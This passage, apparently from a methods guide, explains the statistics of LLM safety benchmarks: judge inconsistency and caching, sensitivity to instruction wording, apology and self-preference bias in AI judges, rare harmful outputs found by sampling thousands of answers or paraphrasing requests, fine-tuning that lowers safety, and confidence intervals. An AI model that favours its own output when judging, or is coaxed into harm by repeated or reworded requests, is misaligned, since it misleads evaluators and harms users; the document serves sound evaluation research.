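Larsen's experiment with 876 harmful requests provides safety data of this kind. At temperature zero, some prompts produced five answers that were identical character for character. Claude 3.5 Haiku had labelled each copy separately, so these prompts are an unplanned fixed-response test.

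The judge gave mixed labels to 1 of the 643 prompts on which Llama 3.1 8B had answered identically five times, and to 9 of 154 such prompts for Qwen 2.5 7B. Across all temperatures used for the two models, its labels differed on 0.44% of pairs of identical Llama answers and 3.61% of pairs of identical Qwen answers. The judge and its instructions were the same for both models, so how often its labels vary depends on the answers as well as on the judge. The judge ran at its default temperature of 1.0, and a lower setting might have reduced the disagreement.

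Larsen concludes that the judge alone caused the mixed labels on at least 9 of the 81 Qwen prompts that had them at temperature zero. The true number could be much higher, since the check covers only prompts with five identical answers. If the judge were equally inconsistent on all 876 prompts, it would produce mixed labels on about 51 of them. This estimate is rough, because answers that repeat exactly are probably short and standard, and longer answers could be harder to label.

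For a benchmark of 200 responses, the two disagreement rates imply that the score typically moves by 0.33 and 0.95 points between gradings. The second figure is close to the 1.12 points that newly sampled responses contribute in the running example. It slightly overstates the judge's inconsistency, since Larsen used three labels and some of the disagreements would disappear with two. Still, storing the responses doesn't always make a comparison precise. If a tester grades the same 200 Qwen answers under old and new instructions, chance alone would typically separate the two scores by about 1.3 points (0.95 × √2), so a real effect of one point would be easy to miss.

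### When the verdict comes from storage too

The fixed-response test works only if the tester stores the responses but not the verdicts. If a response cache also stores the judge's verdicts, every regrading returns the first verdict and the measured disagreement is zero. With such a cache, each group of five identical answers in Larsen's data could have received one verdict, and all 10 prompts with mixed labels would have looked stable.

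Reusing a stored verdict for identical responses also repeats any mistake in it. Suppose a model refuses a request five times in the same words, and the judge has a 4% chance of calling that refusal harmful. An error usually affects only one of the five responses if the judge grades each separately, but all five if they share a stored verdict. The expected error rate is the same, but collecting more responses per prompt no longer averages out the judge's errors when the verdict is shared.

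A tester may not know whether verdicts come from a cache. Ayyagari did nothing to prevent the cloud platform from reusing verdicts, and notes that because some verdicts changed, a cache cannot have answered every request, though it could have answered some. If it did, the true disagreement rates are higher than the published ones.

A calculation suggests that caching didn't produce Haiku's low rate. Suppose the platform stored the first verdict on each item and returned it for half of the later requests. Over ten runs, this would cut the pair disagreement rate by only 30%. To reduce a 5% rate to 0.13%, the cache would have had to answer about 98% of later requests for Haiku. Much of the difference between the judges is therefore probably real, unless the platform treated their requests very differently.

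Ayyagari suggests adding a short meaningless string to each request so that no two are identical. This bypasses any cache that requires an exact match, but it also slightly changes the judge's input each time. If the tester controls the cache, turning it off for the judge is better because the input stays the same.

Missing verdicts can also make gradings differ. In a second pilot, about 24% of the Gemini judge's replies contained no readable verdict because the model repeated itself until it reached the length limit. Ayyagari solved this by requiring a fixed format. In a safety test, a program that counts unreadable verdicts as "safe" would report a lower harmful-response rate, and that rate would vary with the number of unreadable verdicts.

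### Rewording the judge's instructions

A judge that gives the same verdict every time under one set of instructions can still produce a quite different rate when those instructions change slightly. The April 2026 study *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* tested this with stored responses from six models to 400 HarmBench requests. One judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded every response at temperature zero under twelve sets of instructions.

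Every version defined harm as specific, actionable information that enables the harmful behaviour. The judge had to check each claim in the response separately in half of the versions, and give one overall assessment in the other half. Half of each group also gave the judge the role of an expert. Each of the four combinations came in three wordings. The last column of the table shows the largest change between wordings of the same combination.

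| Tested model | Lowest harmful-response rate | Highest harmful-response rate | Largest change from wording alone, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% | 20.1 |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% | 14.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% | 13.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% | 10.7 |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% | 3.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% | 2.1 |

Most of the variation came from seemingly unimportant phrasing. One wording described the judge as a "senior AI safety evaluator", another as a "seasoned content safety specialist". The second was in a set of wordings that gave DeepSeek V3 its highest rate in all four combinations. The wordings also differed in other ways, so these descriptions may not be the cause.

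Random variation in the judge can't explain changes as large as the 24 points between DeepSeek V3's lowest and highest rates. In Ayyagari's experiment, the same judge model had a pair disagreement rate of 3.57%. At that rate, regrading 400 responses without changing the wording would typically move the score by about 0.7 points.

Most of the effect came from the 100 copyright requests. Their harmful-response rate varied by 39.6 points across the twelve versions, while no other category's rate varied by more than 5.4. Copyright requests were also very unstable in Larsen's data. A benchmark without such requests would probably be much less sensitive to the wording. The judge found no harmful responses to harassment requests under any version.

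The wording also affected which model looked safer. DeepSeek V3 had the highest rate under all twelve versions, but whether GLM-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the higher rate depended on the version. Two laboratories using different wordings could therefore grade the same stored responses with the same judge and rank GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in opposite orders, however many times they repeated the grading.

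Nobody labelled the responses by hand, so the study can't show whether 13.3% or 37.5% is closer to the truth for DeepSeek V3. Averaging over all twelve wordings would make the result less dependent on any one of them, but the average could still be wrong if most of the wordings were too strict or too lenient.

Replacing the judge can also shift the rate in one direction. Larsen compared the labels that Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B gave to 35,005 answers from Llama and Qwen. The two judges agreed on 89.1% of the answers, mostly because both labelled the great majority as refusals. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.62, where 1 is perfect. Claude labelled 8.3% of the answers as full compliance, while Llama 70B labelled 5.6% that way.

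Claude labelled as full compliance 940 answers that Llama 70B had labelled as refusals, and the reverse happened only 6 times, so the disagreements were not random. Running either judge more times would have given a more precise estimate of that judge's rate, but it would not have closed the gap between the two rates.

### Consistent and wrong

A judge that labels every response "safe" is perfectly consistent. In the running example, it would label 95% of the responses correctly but report a harmful-response rate of zero.

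A less extreme judge could be just as misleading. Suppose it identifies every harmful response but also flags 3% of the safe ones, always for the same superficial reason. The measured rate in the example would be 5% + 0.03 × 95%, or about 7.9%. Regrading the responses would give the same score every time, so the fixed-response test would show no noise.

In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) found that eleven judges released in 2023 and 2024 based verdicts on such superficial reasons. They copied answers to safety-related prompts and added only an apology at the start of each copy. In one example, the apology says that a chatbot cannot respond, but the requested conspiracy posts still follow. Each judge then judged which version was safer, and the correct answer was always a tie.

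GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with the apology almost every time, and most of the other judges favoured it too, but Command R favoured the version without it. The effect was smaller in a more realistic test with answers from two different models, where adding an apology to one model's answers changed its share of wins by up to 15 percentage points.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also reran the judges at temperature zero. Three of them changed between 3.1% and 5.7% of their results, and the rest changed almost none. Claude 3 Haiku was one of the steady judges, yet it strongly favoured apologies, and swapping the order of two answers moved a model's share of wins by up to 29 points. A tester who chose a judge by rerunning it would have missed these biases and rated Claude 3 Haiku highly.

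These judges are now old, and all of them compared pairs of answers, whereas most safety benchmarks grade one answer at a time. Newer judges may handle apologies better. But RAND's *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), a tool for testing judges, still lists the general problem among judges' known weaknesses. The list includes sensitivity to prompt wording, a preference for long answers and a preference for the judge's own output.

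Ayyagari's data contain a possible case of self-preference. Gemini 2.5 Pro, as judge, ranked its own answers above those of Qwen3-235B in all ten runs on Arena-Hard, while all three Claude judges ranked Qwen3-235B higher. Gemini may favour its own style, or the judges may have differed in how they treated answers cut off by a length limit. Gemini's consistency across ten runs doesn't show which ranking is right.

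Taking a majority vote over several runs doesn't correct a judge that usually grades an answer wrongly, and can make the error more likely. Yagubyan found that a vote of 11 runs matched the majority verdict of all 50 with 95% probability on average, and recommends repeated voting for important evaluations. But the 50-run verdict is only the judge's most frequent verdict, which can be wrong. If a judge wrongly calls a safe response harmful 70% of the time, a vote of 11 runs gets it wrong 92% of the time.

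Testers therefore need to measure correctness separately from stability. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) measures correctness with the F1 score, which is high only if the judge finds most of the harmful items and most of the items it flags are harmful. It measures stability by the agreement between repeated runs.

Checking whether a judge is correct requires human labels on a sample that includes both responses it called safe and responses it flagged. Even good agreement with those labels can be misleading. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant point out that if most of the safe responses in the sample contain an apology, a judge that only looks for apologies will agree with the labels. They found that the judges that agreed most with people were not necessarily the least influenced by such wording. Panels of several judges agreed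 more with people and were less easily influenced, but an added apology still affected them.

Stored responses make it easy to test whether an apology changes a judge's verdicts. A tester can add an apology to each harmful response, have the judge grade the new versions, and compare the verdicts with the original ones. The harmful content is the same, so if noticeably more verdicts change than when the judge regrades the unedited responses, the judge is reacting to the apology.

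## Ten thousand answers to each request: measuring rare harmful outputs

If a model gives a harmful answer to a request once in 10,000 tries, a test that samples twenty answers will almost always miss it. To look for such rare answers, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent five open models 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without jailbreaks. They collected 10,000 answers to each request at a temperature of 1.0.

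For comparison, the researchers took a single answer to each request at temperature zero. A small language model trained as a judge scored every answer from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted answers scoring 0.75 or more as harmful. The table shows the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer. The middle column comes from a separate test on 100 of the requests.

| Model | One answer at temperature zero | 100 sampled answers | 10,000 answers at temperature 1.0 |
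|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | Not reported | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 11% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 17% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 5% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | Not reported | 17.9% |

The first and last columns differ in both temperature and number of answers, but the number of answers probably matters much more. One sampled answer can't expose more requests than 100 do, so a single answer from Llama 3.1 8B at the higher temperature would have exposed at most about 11% of them.

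The ranking of the models also changes with the number of answers. With 100 answers per request, Qwen 2.5 7B looks worse than Llama 3.1 8B, but with 10,000 it looks better. Angell and colleagues put the crossover at about 1,000 answers.

### How rare answers add up

If a prompt has a 0.0001 probability of producing a harmful answer on each run, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 10,000 fresh responses is about 63%, by the any-of-k formula 1 − (1 − p)^k (here, 1 − 0.9999^10,000). The chance is below 100% because 10,000 responses contain one harmful answer only on average, and some sets contain two or more while others contain none.

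| Harm probability | 1 answer | 100 answers | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.001% | 0.1% | 9.5% |

A tiny harm probability can account for most of the any-of-k rate when k is large, while barely affecting the average. In the running example, 90% of prompts never draw a harmful response. Suppose they instead draw one in every 10,000 tries on average. The harmful-response rate rises from 5% to 5.009%, and the any-of-5 rate stays at about 9.7%, but the any-of-10,000 rate rises from 10% to 67%.

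By the same arithmetic, the 74% for Llama 3.1 8B gives only a minimum for its average rate. If all 313 requests had the same harm probability, a probability of 1 in 7,400 would produce the 74%. If the probabilities differ between requests, the average must be higher, but the 74% alone isn't enough to calculate how much higher.

Two models' ranking can reverse as the number of answers per prompt grows, because these probabilities are spread differently across prompts. Compare the original running example with a model that, for every prompt, gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 tries on average. The second model's average rate is 0.1%, a fiftieth of the first's. Its any-of-k rate overtakes the first model's at about 105 answers per prompt, because the first model's can never exceed 10%. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models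 under Best-of-N Sampling*, use this spread to predict the any-of-1,000 rate from 100 answers per prompt, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points.

### What a run of safe answers rules out

A tester who sees no harmful answers in k runs can still calculate an upper bound on p, the probability of a harmful answer. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which k safe answers in a row would have a 5% chance, so (1 − p)^k = 0.05. For large k, this bound is about 3/k.

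| Fresh answers, all safe | 95% upper bound on the harm probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

A model that refuses twenty times in a row could still give a harmful answer once in every seven or eight tries. Twenty answers are usually enough to find the majority label, as Larsen did, but far too few to show that a model never gives the other label.

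The bound is valid only if each answer is newly generated. If a response cache returns one stored refusal ten times, the tester has one observation and the bound is 95%, not 26%. Ten thousand copies would also give 95%, but a tester who mistook them for fresh answers would report 0.03%.

Pooling answers across prompts gives a tighter bound, but only for the average over those prompts. Suppose five answers to each of 200 prompts are all safe. The upper bound on the average harm probability for these 200 prompts is then 0.3% (3/1,000). For the population the prompts were sampled from, the bound is 1.5% (3/200), because the population could contain a few prompts that always produce a harmful answer, and the sample could have missed them all.

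A bound also applies only to the exact wording tested. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, write 25 paraphrases of nearly every request and estimated the harm probability of each. Some paraphrases raised the probability by several orders of magnitude. In the 100-request test, Llama 3.1 8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of requests in their original wording, and to 61% when the researchers used the paraphrase of each request with the highest estimated harm probability.

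### When the judge raises false alarms

A judge accurate enough for an ordinary benchmark can be too inaccurate for a test with 10,000 answers per prompt. Suppose it wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000, and its mistakes are independent. With one answer per prompt, these false alarms add 0.01 percentage points to the measured rate. With 10,000 answers per prompt, 63% of prompts get at least one false alarm, even if the model never gives a harmful answer.

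Angell and colleagues report no human check of the answers their judge flagged, and they list the judge as a possible source of error. If the judge wrongly flagged Olmo's answers at a constant rate, their results imply that the rate was low, at most about 2 in 100,000. A rate of 1 in 10,000 would have left at least 63% of Olmo's requests with a flagged answer, but only 17.9% had one.

That limit doesn't apply to the other models. If the judge raised false alarms on Llama 3.1 8B's answers about seven times as often as Olmo's result allows, false alarms alone would explain Llama's 74%. A gap of this size is possible, since Larsen's judge was about eight times as inconsistent on one model's repeated answers as on another's. False alarms may also cluster on requests where a safe answer discusses the subject at length. The study shows convincingly that repeated sampling produces more flagged answers,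 but the true share of requests with a harmful answer could be well below 74%.

Other studies have checked the StrongREJECT judge against human labels. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people relabelled 6,642 answers that the judge had flagged, mostly answers to jailbreak attempts. The paper gives counts of 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless answers, but prints the percentages the other way round, as 78% harmful and 22% harmless. The counts are probably right, because the paper also reports fewer answers at each higher level of harm. If so, only 22% of the flagged answers were harmful. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) reports that 54% to 59% were harmful in a smaller check of 400 flagged answers, and that most repeated runs contained several harmful answers.

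Several flagged answers are better evidence than one. If each flagged answer has an independent 22% chance of being harmful, a prompt with five of them has a 71% chance of having produced at least one harmful answer. *A Coin Flip for Safety* therefore recommends collecting several flagged answers per prompt instead of stopping at the first. Assuming independence is optimistic, because a judge that misreads one answer to a request may misread similar answers in the same way.

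When a judge checks thousands of answers for rare harmful outputs, missed harmful answers distort the result much less than false alarms do. The judging system for *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) misses 16.4% of hazardous responses and wrongly flags 37.9% of safe ones. At that miss rate, if each answer to a prompt had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful, the judge would still have a 57% chance of correctly flagging at least one harmful answer in 10,000 tries, compared with 63% for a perfect judge. At that false-alarm rate, just five safe answers would have a 91% chance of producing at least one flag if the errors were independent.

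MLCommons tuned its system to miss few hazardous responses, accepting more false alarms as a result. It grades models relative to a fixed reference, which offsets some of the error that affects both. A tester measuring an any-of-k rate needs fewer false alarms, even if the system then misses more hazardous responses.

To prove in advance that a judge is accurate enough, a tester would need about 30,000 human-checked safe answers without a false alarm, which by the 3/k rule would show that the false-alarm rate is below 1 in 10,000. Checking the flagged answers afterwards takes much less work. Olmo gave over three million answers in this study, but the judge flagged answers to only 56 requests. People could read the flagged answers to each of those requests until they found a harmful one or ran out.

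### Estimating small probabilities with fewer answers

Plain sampling is wasteful when harmful answers are rare, because nearly all the answers are safe. Importance sampling reduces the waste by drawing answers from a second model that gives harmful answers more often, then correcting for the difference. The estimate of the harm probability is

(1/k) × the sum over the k answers of h(x) × p(x)/q(x).

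Here x is an answer drawn from the second model, and h(x) is 1 if the judge labels it harmful and 0 otherwise. The tested model would write exactly x with probability p(x), and the second model would do so with probability q(x). The software can calculate both by multiplying the probabilities of the successive word-pieces.

Suppose every harmful answer is 2,000 times as likely under the second model, so the harm probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.2. About 100 of 500 answers from that model are then harmful. Each counts as 1/2,000 of a harmful answer, so the estimate is (100/2,000)/500, or 0.0001, with a standard error of about 9% of the estimate. Plain sampling would need about 1.25 million answers for the same precision, and 500 such answers would have a 95% chance of including no harmful ones.

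Real savings are smaller because the ratio p(x)/q(x) varies from one answer to another, and a few answers with large ratios can dominate the sum. The second model must also be able to produce every harmful answer the tested model could give. The estimate is correct on average for any second model that meets this condition, but a poor choice makes it very noisy.

Angell and colleagues built their second models by modifying the tested ones. They report that importance sampling matched the results of plain sampling with 10,000 answers while using 10 to 20 times fewer, and that 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. They also tested the method on excessive agreement with the user and on invented facts, and its advantage over plain sampling was larger for the rarer of the two.

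The comparison is weakest for the rarest answers, where the method would be most useful. At a harm probability of 1 in 10,000, 10,000 plain answers contain one harmful answer on average. If a tester finds exactly one, the 95% interval runs from about 0.0003% to 0.056%, so the brute-force figure is only a rough estimate. The researchers acknowledge this problem. They also excluded every request whose 10,000 answers included no harmful one. Among requests with very low harm probabilities, this keeps only those where a harmful answer happened to turn up, so their brute-force estimates are too high.

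Extremely small estimates need particular caution. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was about 5 in a trillion. The true probability could be much higher if the second model rarely wrote the kind of harmful answer that Phi-4 would be most likely to give. Importance sampling also does not correct the judge's errors. If the judge flags 1 in 10,000 safe answers from the tested model, the method will estimate a harmful-answer rate of about 1 in 10,000 even if the model is perfectly safe.

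The method in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) needs no second model. It starts many answers at once and pauses them at intervals. At each pause, it groups the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to become harmful, then copies some from the promising groups and drops some from the crowded ones. Each answer carries a weight, which the method adjusts so that each group's total weight stays the same. The final estimate is the total weight of the harmful answers.

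This estimate is correct on average however the tester forms the groups, though good groups make it more precise. Many of the finished answers share an opening, so they aren't independent, and the ordinary formula for a proportion would give the wrong standard error. A tester can measure the uncertainty by repeating the whole procedure with fresh answers.

The method also suits stored answers. If the tester later changes the definition of harm, regrading the same answers with the same weights still gives a result that is correct on average. With importance sampling, a second model chosen for the old definition may seldom produce answers that are harmful under the new one. Both methods need access to the model's internal workings, so outside testers can't normally use them on commercial models. They can still use plain sampling, but Liu and colleagues estimate that it may take about a million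 answers to measure a probability of around 1 in 100,000.

### One determined user or millions of ordinary ones

The any-of-k rate matters when somebody is willing to keep asking, whether that is a person who tries a few times or a program that sends the same request thousands of times. A user who needs one answer in 10,000 also has to recognise it among the other 9,999, and may run into the same false alarms as the tester. The service may also intervene. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out commercial models partly because harmful queries often led to account suspensions. For such services, the any-of-10 rate may reflect a realistic user's chances better than the any-of-10,000 rate.

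The average harm probability is usually the relevant figure for a widely deployed model, although wide deployment is often given as a reason to measure any-of-k rates. If millions of people each ask once, the expected number of harmful answers is the number of requests times the average harm probability, whether the risk is concentrated in a few prompts or spread over all of them. Angell and colleagues give the example of a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. This produces one harmful output a day on average, and none on about 37% of days.

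Liu and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the 2.5 billion messages that ChatGPT reportedly receives each day. A behaviour with a probability of one in a million would occur about 2,500 times a day. This estimate holds only if the probability is an average over all messages, but a safety benchmark contains only requests that the model should refuse. If one message in 1,000 is such a request and the model answers one in 10,000 of those harmfully, the expected number of harmful answers is 250 a day.

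Measuring an average this low still takes a large number of answers, but it is better to spread them over more prompts. Collecting thousands of answers per prompt is worthwhile when the tester wants to know which requests can fail at all.

Angell and colleagues also use their estimates to predict the highest harm probability among held-out requests. If a share F of requests has a harm probability below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new requests exceeds it is 1 − F^n. They split 7,725 paraphrases at random, used 30% to estimate F, and predicted the other 70% well. However, the paraphrases came from only 309 original requests, so a random split would put versions of the same request in both groups. The test therefore shows less about requests on new subjects.

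### Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing

Broadwater's method, Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing, covers the range between three and 10,000 answers per prompt. He borrowed the idea from electronics, where engineers use heat or vibration to make faults appear sooner. His method stresses a model by raising its temperature setting and repeating requests.

Broadwater drew about 90 prompts from AIR-BENCH 2024, a safety benchmark based on regulations and company policies, with five from each of 18 risk categories. Four models answered every prompt 100 times at temperature zero, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers. He reviewed 100 of its labels by hand but reports no error rate.

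He calculated failure rates under three definitions. The strict one counts only harmful answers. The medium one adds answers that don't explicitly refuse, even if they give no harmful instructions, and the broad one also adds gibberish. The table shows the results for two of the models at temperature zero.

| Definition of failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.2 |
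| Medium | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 |
| Broad | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 |

Gemma fails more often under every definition of failure, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the definition. The broad definition also makes GPT-OSS-20B look safer at higher temperatures, with a failure rate of about 3% at 0.8 compared with 8% at zero. Most of its failures at temperature zero were gibberish, so the rate may have fallen because its answers became more coherent rather than safer.

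Broadwater contrasts these rates with the models' nearly equal scores on the shallow test, 0.978 for Gemma and 0.989 for GPT-OSS-20B, where 1 is perfect. The number of answers can't explain the contrast, since it doesn't bias an average, and both tests used the same prompts and temperature. The shallow test gave half a point to answers that didn't explicitly refuse. Applying that scoring to the deep test's labels gives about 0.88 for Gemma and 0.92 for GPT-OSS-20B. Chance is very unlikely to produce the gap between Gemma's two scores, so the tests probably differed in some other way.

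Collecting more answers lowered the share of prompts with no failures for all four models in the deeper test, but estimates of average failure rates settled after about 20 to 50 answers per prompt. That many answers is enough to measure failure rates of several percent. However, 50 safe answers to a prompt are still consistent with a harm probability of up to 6%, and Angell and colleagues were looking for events hundreds of times rarer.

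Broadwater converts the broad rates into about 19,500 expected failures per 100,000 queries for Gemma and 7,800 for GPT-OSS-20B. These figures apply only to queries like the benchmark's, not to ordinary use. They are also less certain than estimates from 9,000 independent answers per model would be, because the answers cover only 90 prompts. The standard error of Gemma's 19.5% rate could be as high as about 4.2 percentage points.

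## SORRY-Bench run five times: telling a changed model from noise

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on examples of a particular task. It can make the model more willing to answer harmful requests, even when the examples are harmless. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* and checked how much the measurement varies when the model stays the same.

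The team, from Canada's National Research Council, fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two general-purpose sets of questions and answers. They saved a copy of each model after each of five passes through the data. They tested the copies on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests, ten in each of 44 risk categories. A small language model trained for the task and run at temperature zero classified whether each response gave substantial help.

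The researchers ran the benchmark five times at a temperature of 0.7 on the base models and some of the fine-tuned copies. Scores generally varied more after fine-tuning. The researchers warn that the interpretation of a single run might depend on whether the model got "lucky" or "unlucky". When asked to insult Asian students, one fine-tuned Llama model criticised the user in one response and wrote xenophobic abuse in another.

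Part of the extra variation may result from higher harmful-response rates. With 440 prompts, random sampling of responses can produce a standard deviation between runs of up to 1.4 points when the rate is 10% and up to 2.4 points when it is 50%.

The random seed used in training also matters. The team repeated each fine-tuning five times with different seeds, and in the most extreme case the harmful-response rate ranged from 73% to 82%. At such rates, random sampling of responses alone would separate the lowest and highest of five scores by at most 4.6 points on average, so the seeds probably produced models that really differed in safety.

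Fine-tuning on the original answers substantially raised the rate for both open models with every seed, so the main finding doesn't depend on a lucky run. Smaller effects are less certain. Raising the temperature from zero to 0.7 increased the fine-tuned Llama models' average rate, but Fraser and colleagues note that a team with only one fine-tuned copy might have concluded otherwise.

### What the error bars show

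The error bars in this study run from the lowest to the highest of five scores, so they are not confidence intervals. A confidence interval for the average gets narrower as the tester adds runs, but the gap between the lowest and highest scores gets wider. That gap averages 2.3 standard deviations with five runs and 3.7 with twenty.

In the running example of 200 prompts, five runs with one response per prompt would give a bar about 2.6 points wide on average. Such a bar contains the true 5% rate only about two-thirds of the time, because all five runs use the same prompts. If only those 200 prompts matter, the bar contains the middle of the possible scores about 94% of the time, missing it only when all five runs fall on the same side.

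Five overall scores also give a poor estimate of the variance between runs. Wang simulated 100 questions, each with a 50% chance of a correct answer, and estimated this variance from five overall scores and from the individual answers. The variance of the first estimate was about 500 times that of the second. In the running example, the estimate from overall scores would typically be wrong by about 70%, compared with 7% for the estimate from individual verdicts.

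### Comparing two models on the same prompts

Suppose models A and B each answer the same 400 prompts once. A gives 24 harmful responses (6%) and B gives 36 (9%). Both models respond harmfully to 16 of the prompts.

| | B harmful | B safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmful | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| A safe | 20 | 356 | 376 |
| Total | 36 | 364 | 400 |

If the tester treats the results as separate samples, the standard error of the 3-point difference is

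√(0.06 × 0.94/400 + 0.09 × 0.91/400) = 1.86 points.

The 95% interval runs from −0.6 to 6.6 points. It includes zero, so the test does not show that B is less safe.

Miller recommends comparing the models prompt by prompt instead. The tester scores a prompt as 1 if only B responds harmfully, −1 if only A does, and 0 if the two verdicts match. The average of the 400 scores is still 3%, but its standard error is

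√((28/400 − 0.03²)/400) = 1.31 points.

The 95% interval is now 0.4 to 5.6 points. This is evidence that B is less safe, although the true gap could be very small.

Pairing helps because the two models tend to fail on the same prompts, so the effect of prompt choice partly cancels out. Here pairing halves the variance, as doubling the number of prompts would. If the models' failures were unrelated, both would fail on only about two prompts, and pairing would not reduce the variance.

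An exact version of this comparison, McNemar's test, uses only the 28 prompts on which the models disagree. If the models were equally safe, each disagreement would be equally likely to favor either model. A split at least as uneven as 20 to 8 would then occur 3.6% of the time. Mitra recommends this test for yes-or-no results.

*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) used it to compare Qwen3 models with reasoning turned on and off. Reasoning raised the rate of harmful final answers at all four model sizes. In the largest model, with 8 billion parameters, the rate rose by 1.72 points, and the probability of a split this uneven was 5.35%, just above the conventional 5% limit. That result is weaker evidence than the other three, but it doesn't show that reasoning leaves this model's safety unchanged.

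The comparison included only prompts that had a final answer in both modes, because missing answers can distort the result. Another model in the study, VibeThinker-3B, gave a final answer to only 63.8% of the AILuminate prompts. Of those answers, 18.3% were harmful, but counting the missing ones as safe would have lowered the rate to 11.7%.

Readers who have only the two totals can't make a paired comparison. In the example above, the models could share anywhere from 0 to 24 failures, so the standard error could range from 1.93 down to 0.85 points. Wang's rule of thumb is that the paired standard error is usually close to the standard error of one model's score. The single-model standard errors here are 1.19 points for A and 1.43 for B, and the correct paired value, 1.31, lies between them. However, Wang derived the rule from tests that score whether answers are correct, so it may not hold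 for safety benchmarks.

### Several responses to each prompt

When each model has given several responses per prompt, the tester subtracts one model's share of harmful responses from the other's on each prompt, then calculates the standard error from these differences just as from a single model's shares. The tester should pair prompts, not individual responses, because one model's third response to a prompt has no special connection with the other model's third response.

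Latif and colleagues were testing whether further training could make VibeThinker-3B safer, and they changed their method after single runs gave contradictory results. In one evaluation at temperature zero, a version trained with GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, had a harmful-response rate 3.0 points above the original model's. In a second evaluation with the same recorded settings, its rate was 5.5 points below the original's. A team that ran only one of these evaluations could have reported a clear harm or a clear benefit.

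They then collected eight responses to each of 200 prompts at a temperature of 0.6, and calculated the uncertainty with a bootstrap. This repeatedly draws 200 prompts from the original 200, so some prompts appear more than once and others not at all. All the responses to a prompt stay together. The middle 95% of the results from 5,000 draws form the interval. Drawing the 1,600 responses individually would make the interval too narrow, for the same reason that counting copied responses does.

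The GRPO version's difference from the original was now −0.2 points, with an interval from −1.9 to 1.6. The researchers' own method, ESPG, lowered the rate by 5.5 points, with an interval from 3.5 to 7.6. This is good evidence that the model they trained with ESPG is safer by their judge's standard, but weaker evidence for the method, because they trained only one model with it and SORRY-Bench scores in the Canadian study differed by up to 9 points between training seeds.

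Some benchmarks contain groups of related prompts. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI agents, has 1,249 test items derived from 152 source scenarios, so its bootstrap draws whole scenarios with all their variants. A bootstrap for the full version of SORRY-Bench, which includes rewordings of each request, would likewise draw each request together with its rewordings. Fraser and colleagues did not need this because they used only the original wordings.

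With one independently sampled response per prompt, both a bootstrap over prompts and the ordinary formula for a proportion include variation between generated responses. *ProMoral-Bench* (2026), a test of moral reasoning and safety, states, however, that its bootstrap intervals leave this variation out.

### Small benchmarks and rates near zero

Miller's intervals assume that the average of many independent scores roughly follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that this assumption fails on small benchmarks. The problem is clearest when a model gives no harmful responses, because the estimated standard error is then zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, even though the test hasn't proved that the model is perfectly safe.

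They recommend the Wilson interval for a single rate. It includes every possible true rate that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, using the standard error calculated from that possible rate instead of the observed one. The table compares the two intervals for a benchmark of 200 prompts with one response each.

| Harmful responses | Normal 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
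| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 1.9% |
| 2 | −0.4% to 2.4% | 0.3% to 3.6% |
| 10 | 2.0% to 8.0% | 2.7% to 9.0% |

In the running example, with a true rate of 5%, the normal interval contains the true rate 92.6% of the time instead of 95%. It lies entirely below the true rate in 6.2% of cases and entirely above it in 1.2%, so when it is wrong, it usually makes the model look too safe. The Wilson interval contains the true rate 96.7% of the time. At a true rate of 1%, the normal interval contains the true rate only about 87% of the time, mainly because 13% of runs contain no harmful responses.

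Bowyer and colleagues found similar failures in simulations of up to 100 questions. With 100 questions, normal-approximation intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time. Miller's paired and clustered versions and the bootstrap also did badly on small sets. The bootstrap can't correct a score of zero, because every resample of a set without harmful responses also contains none.

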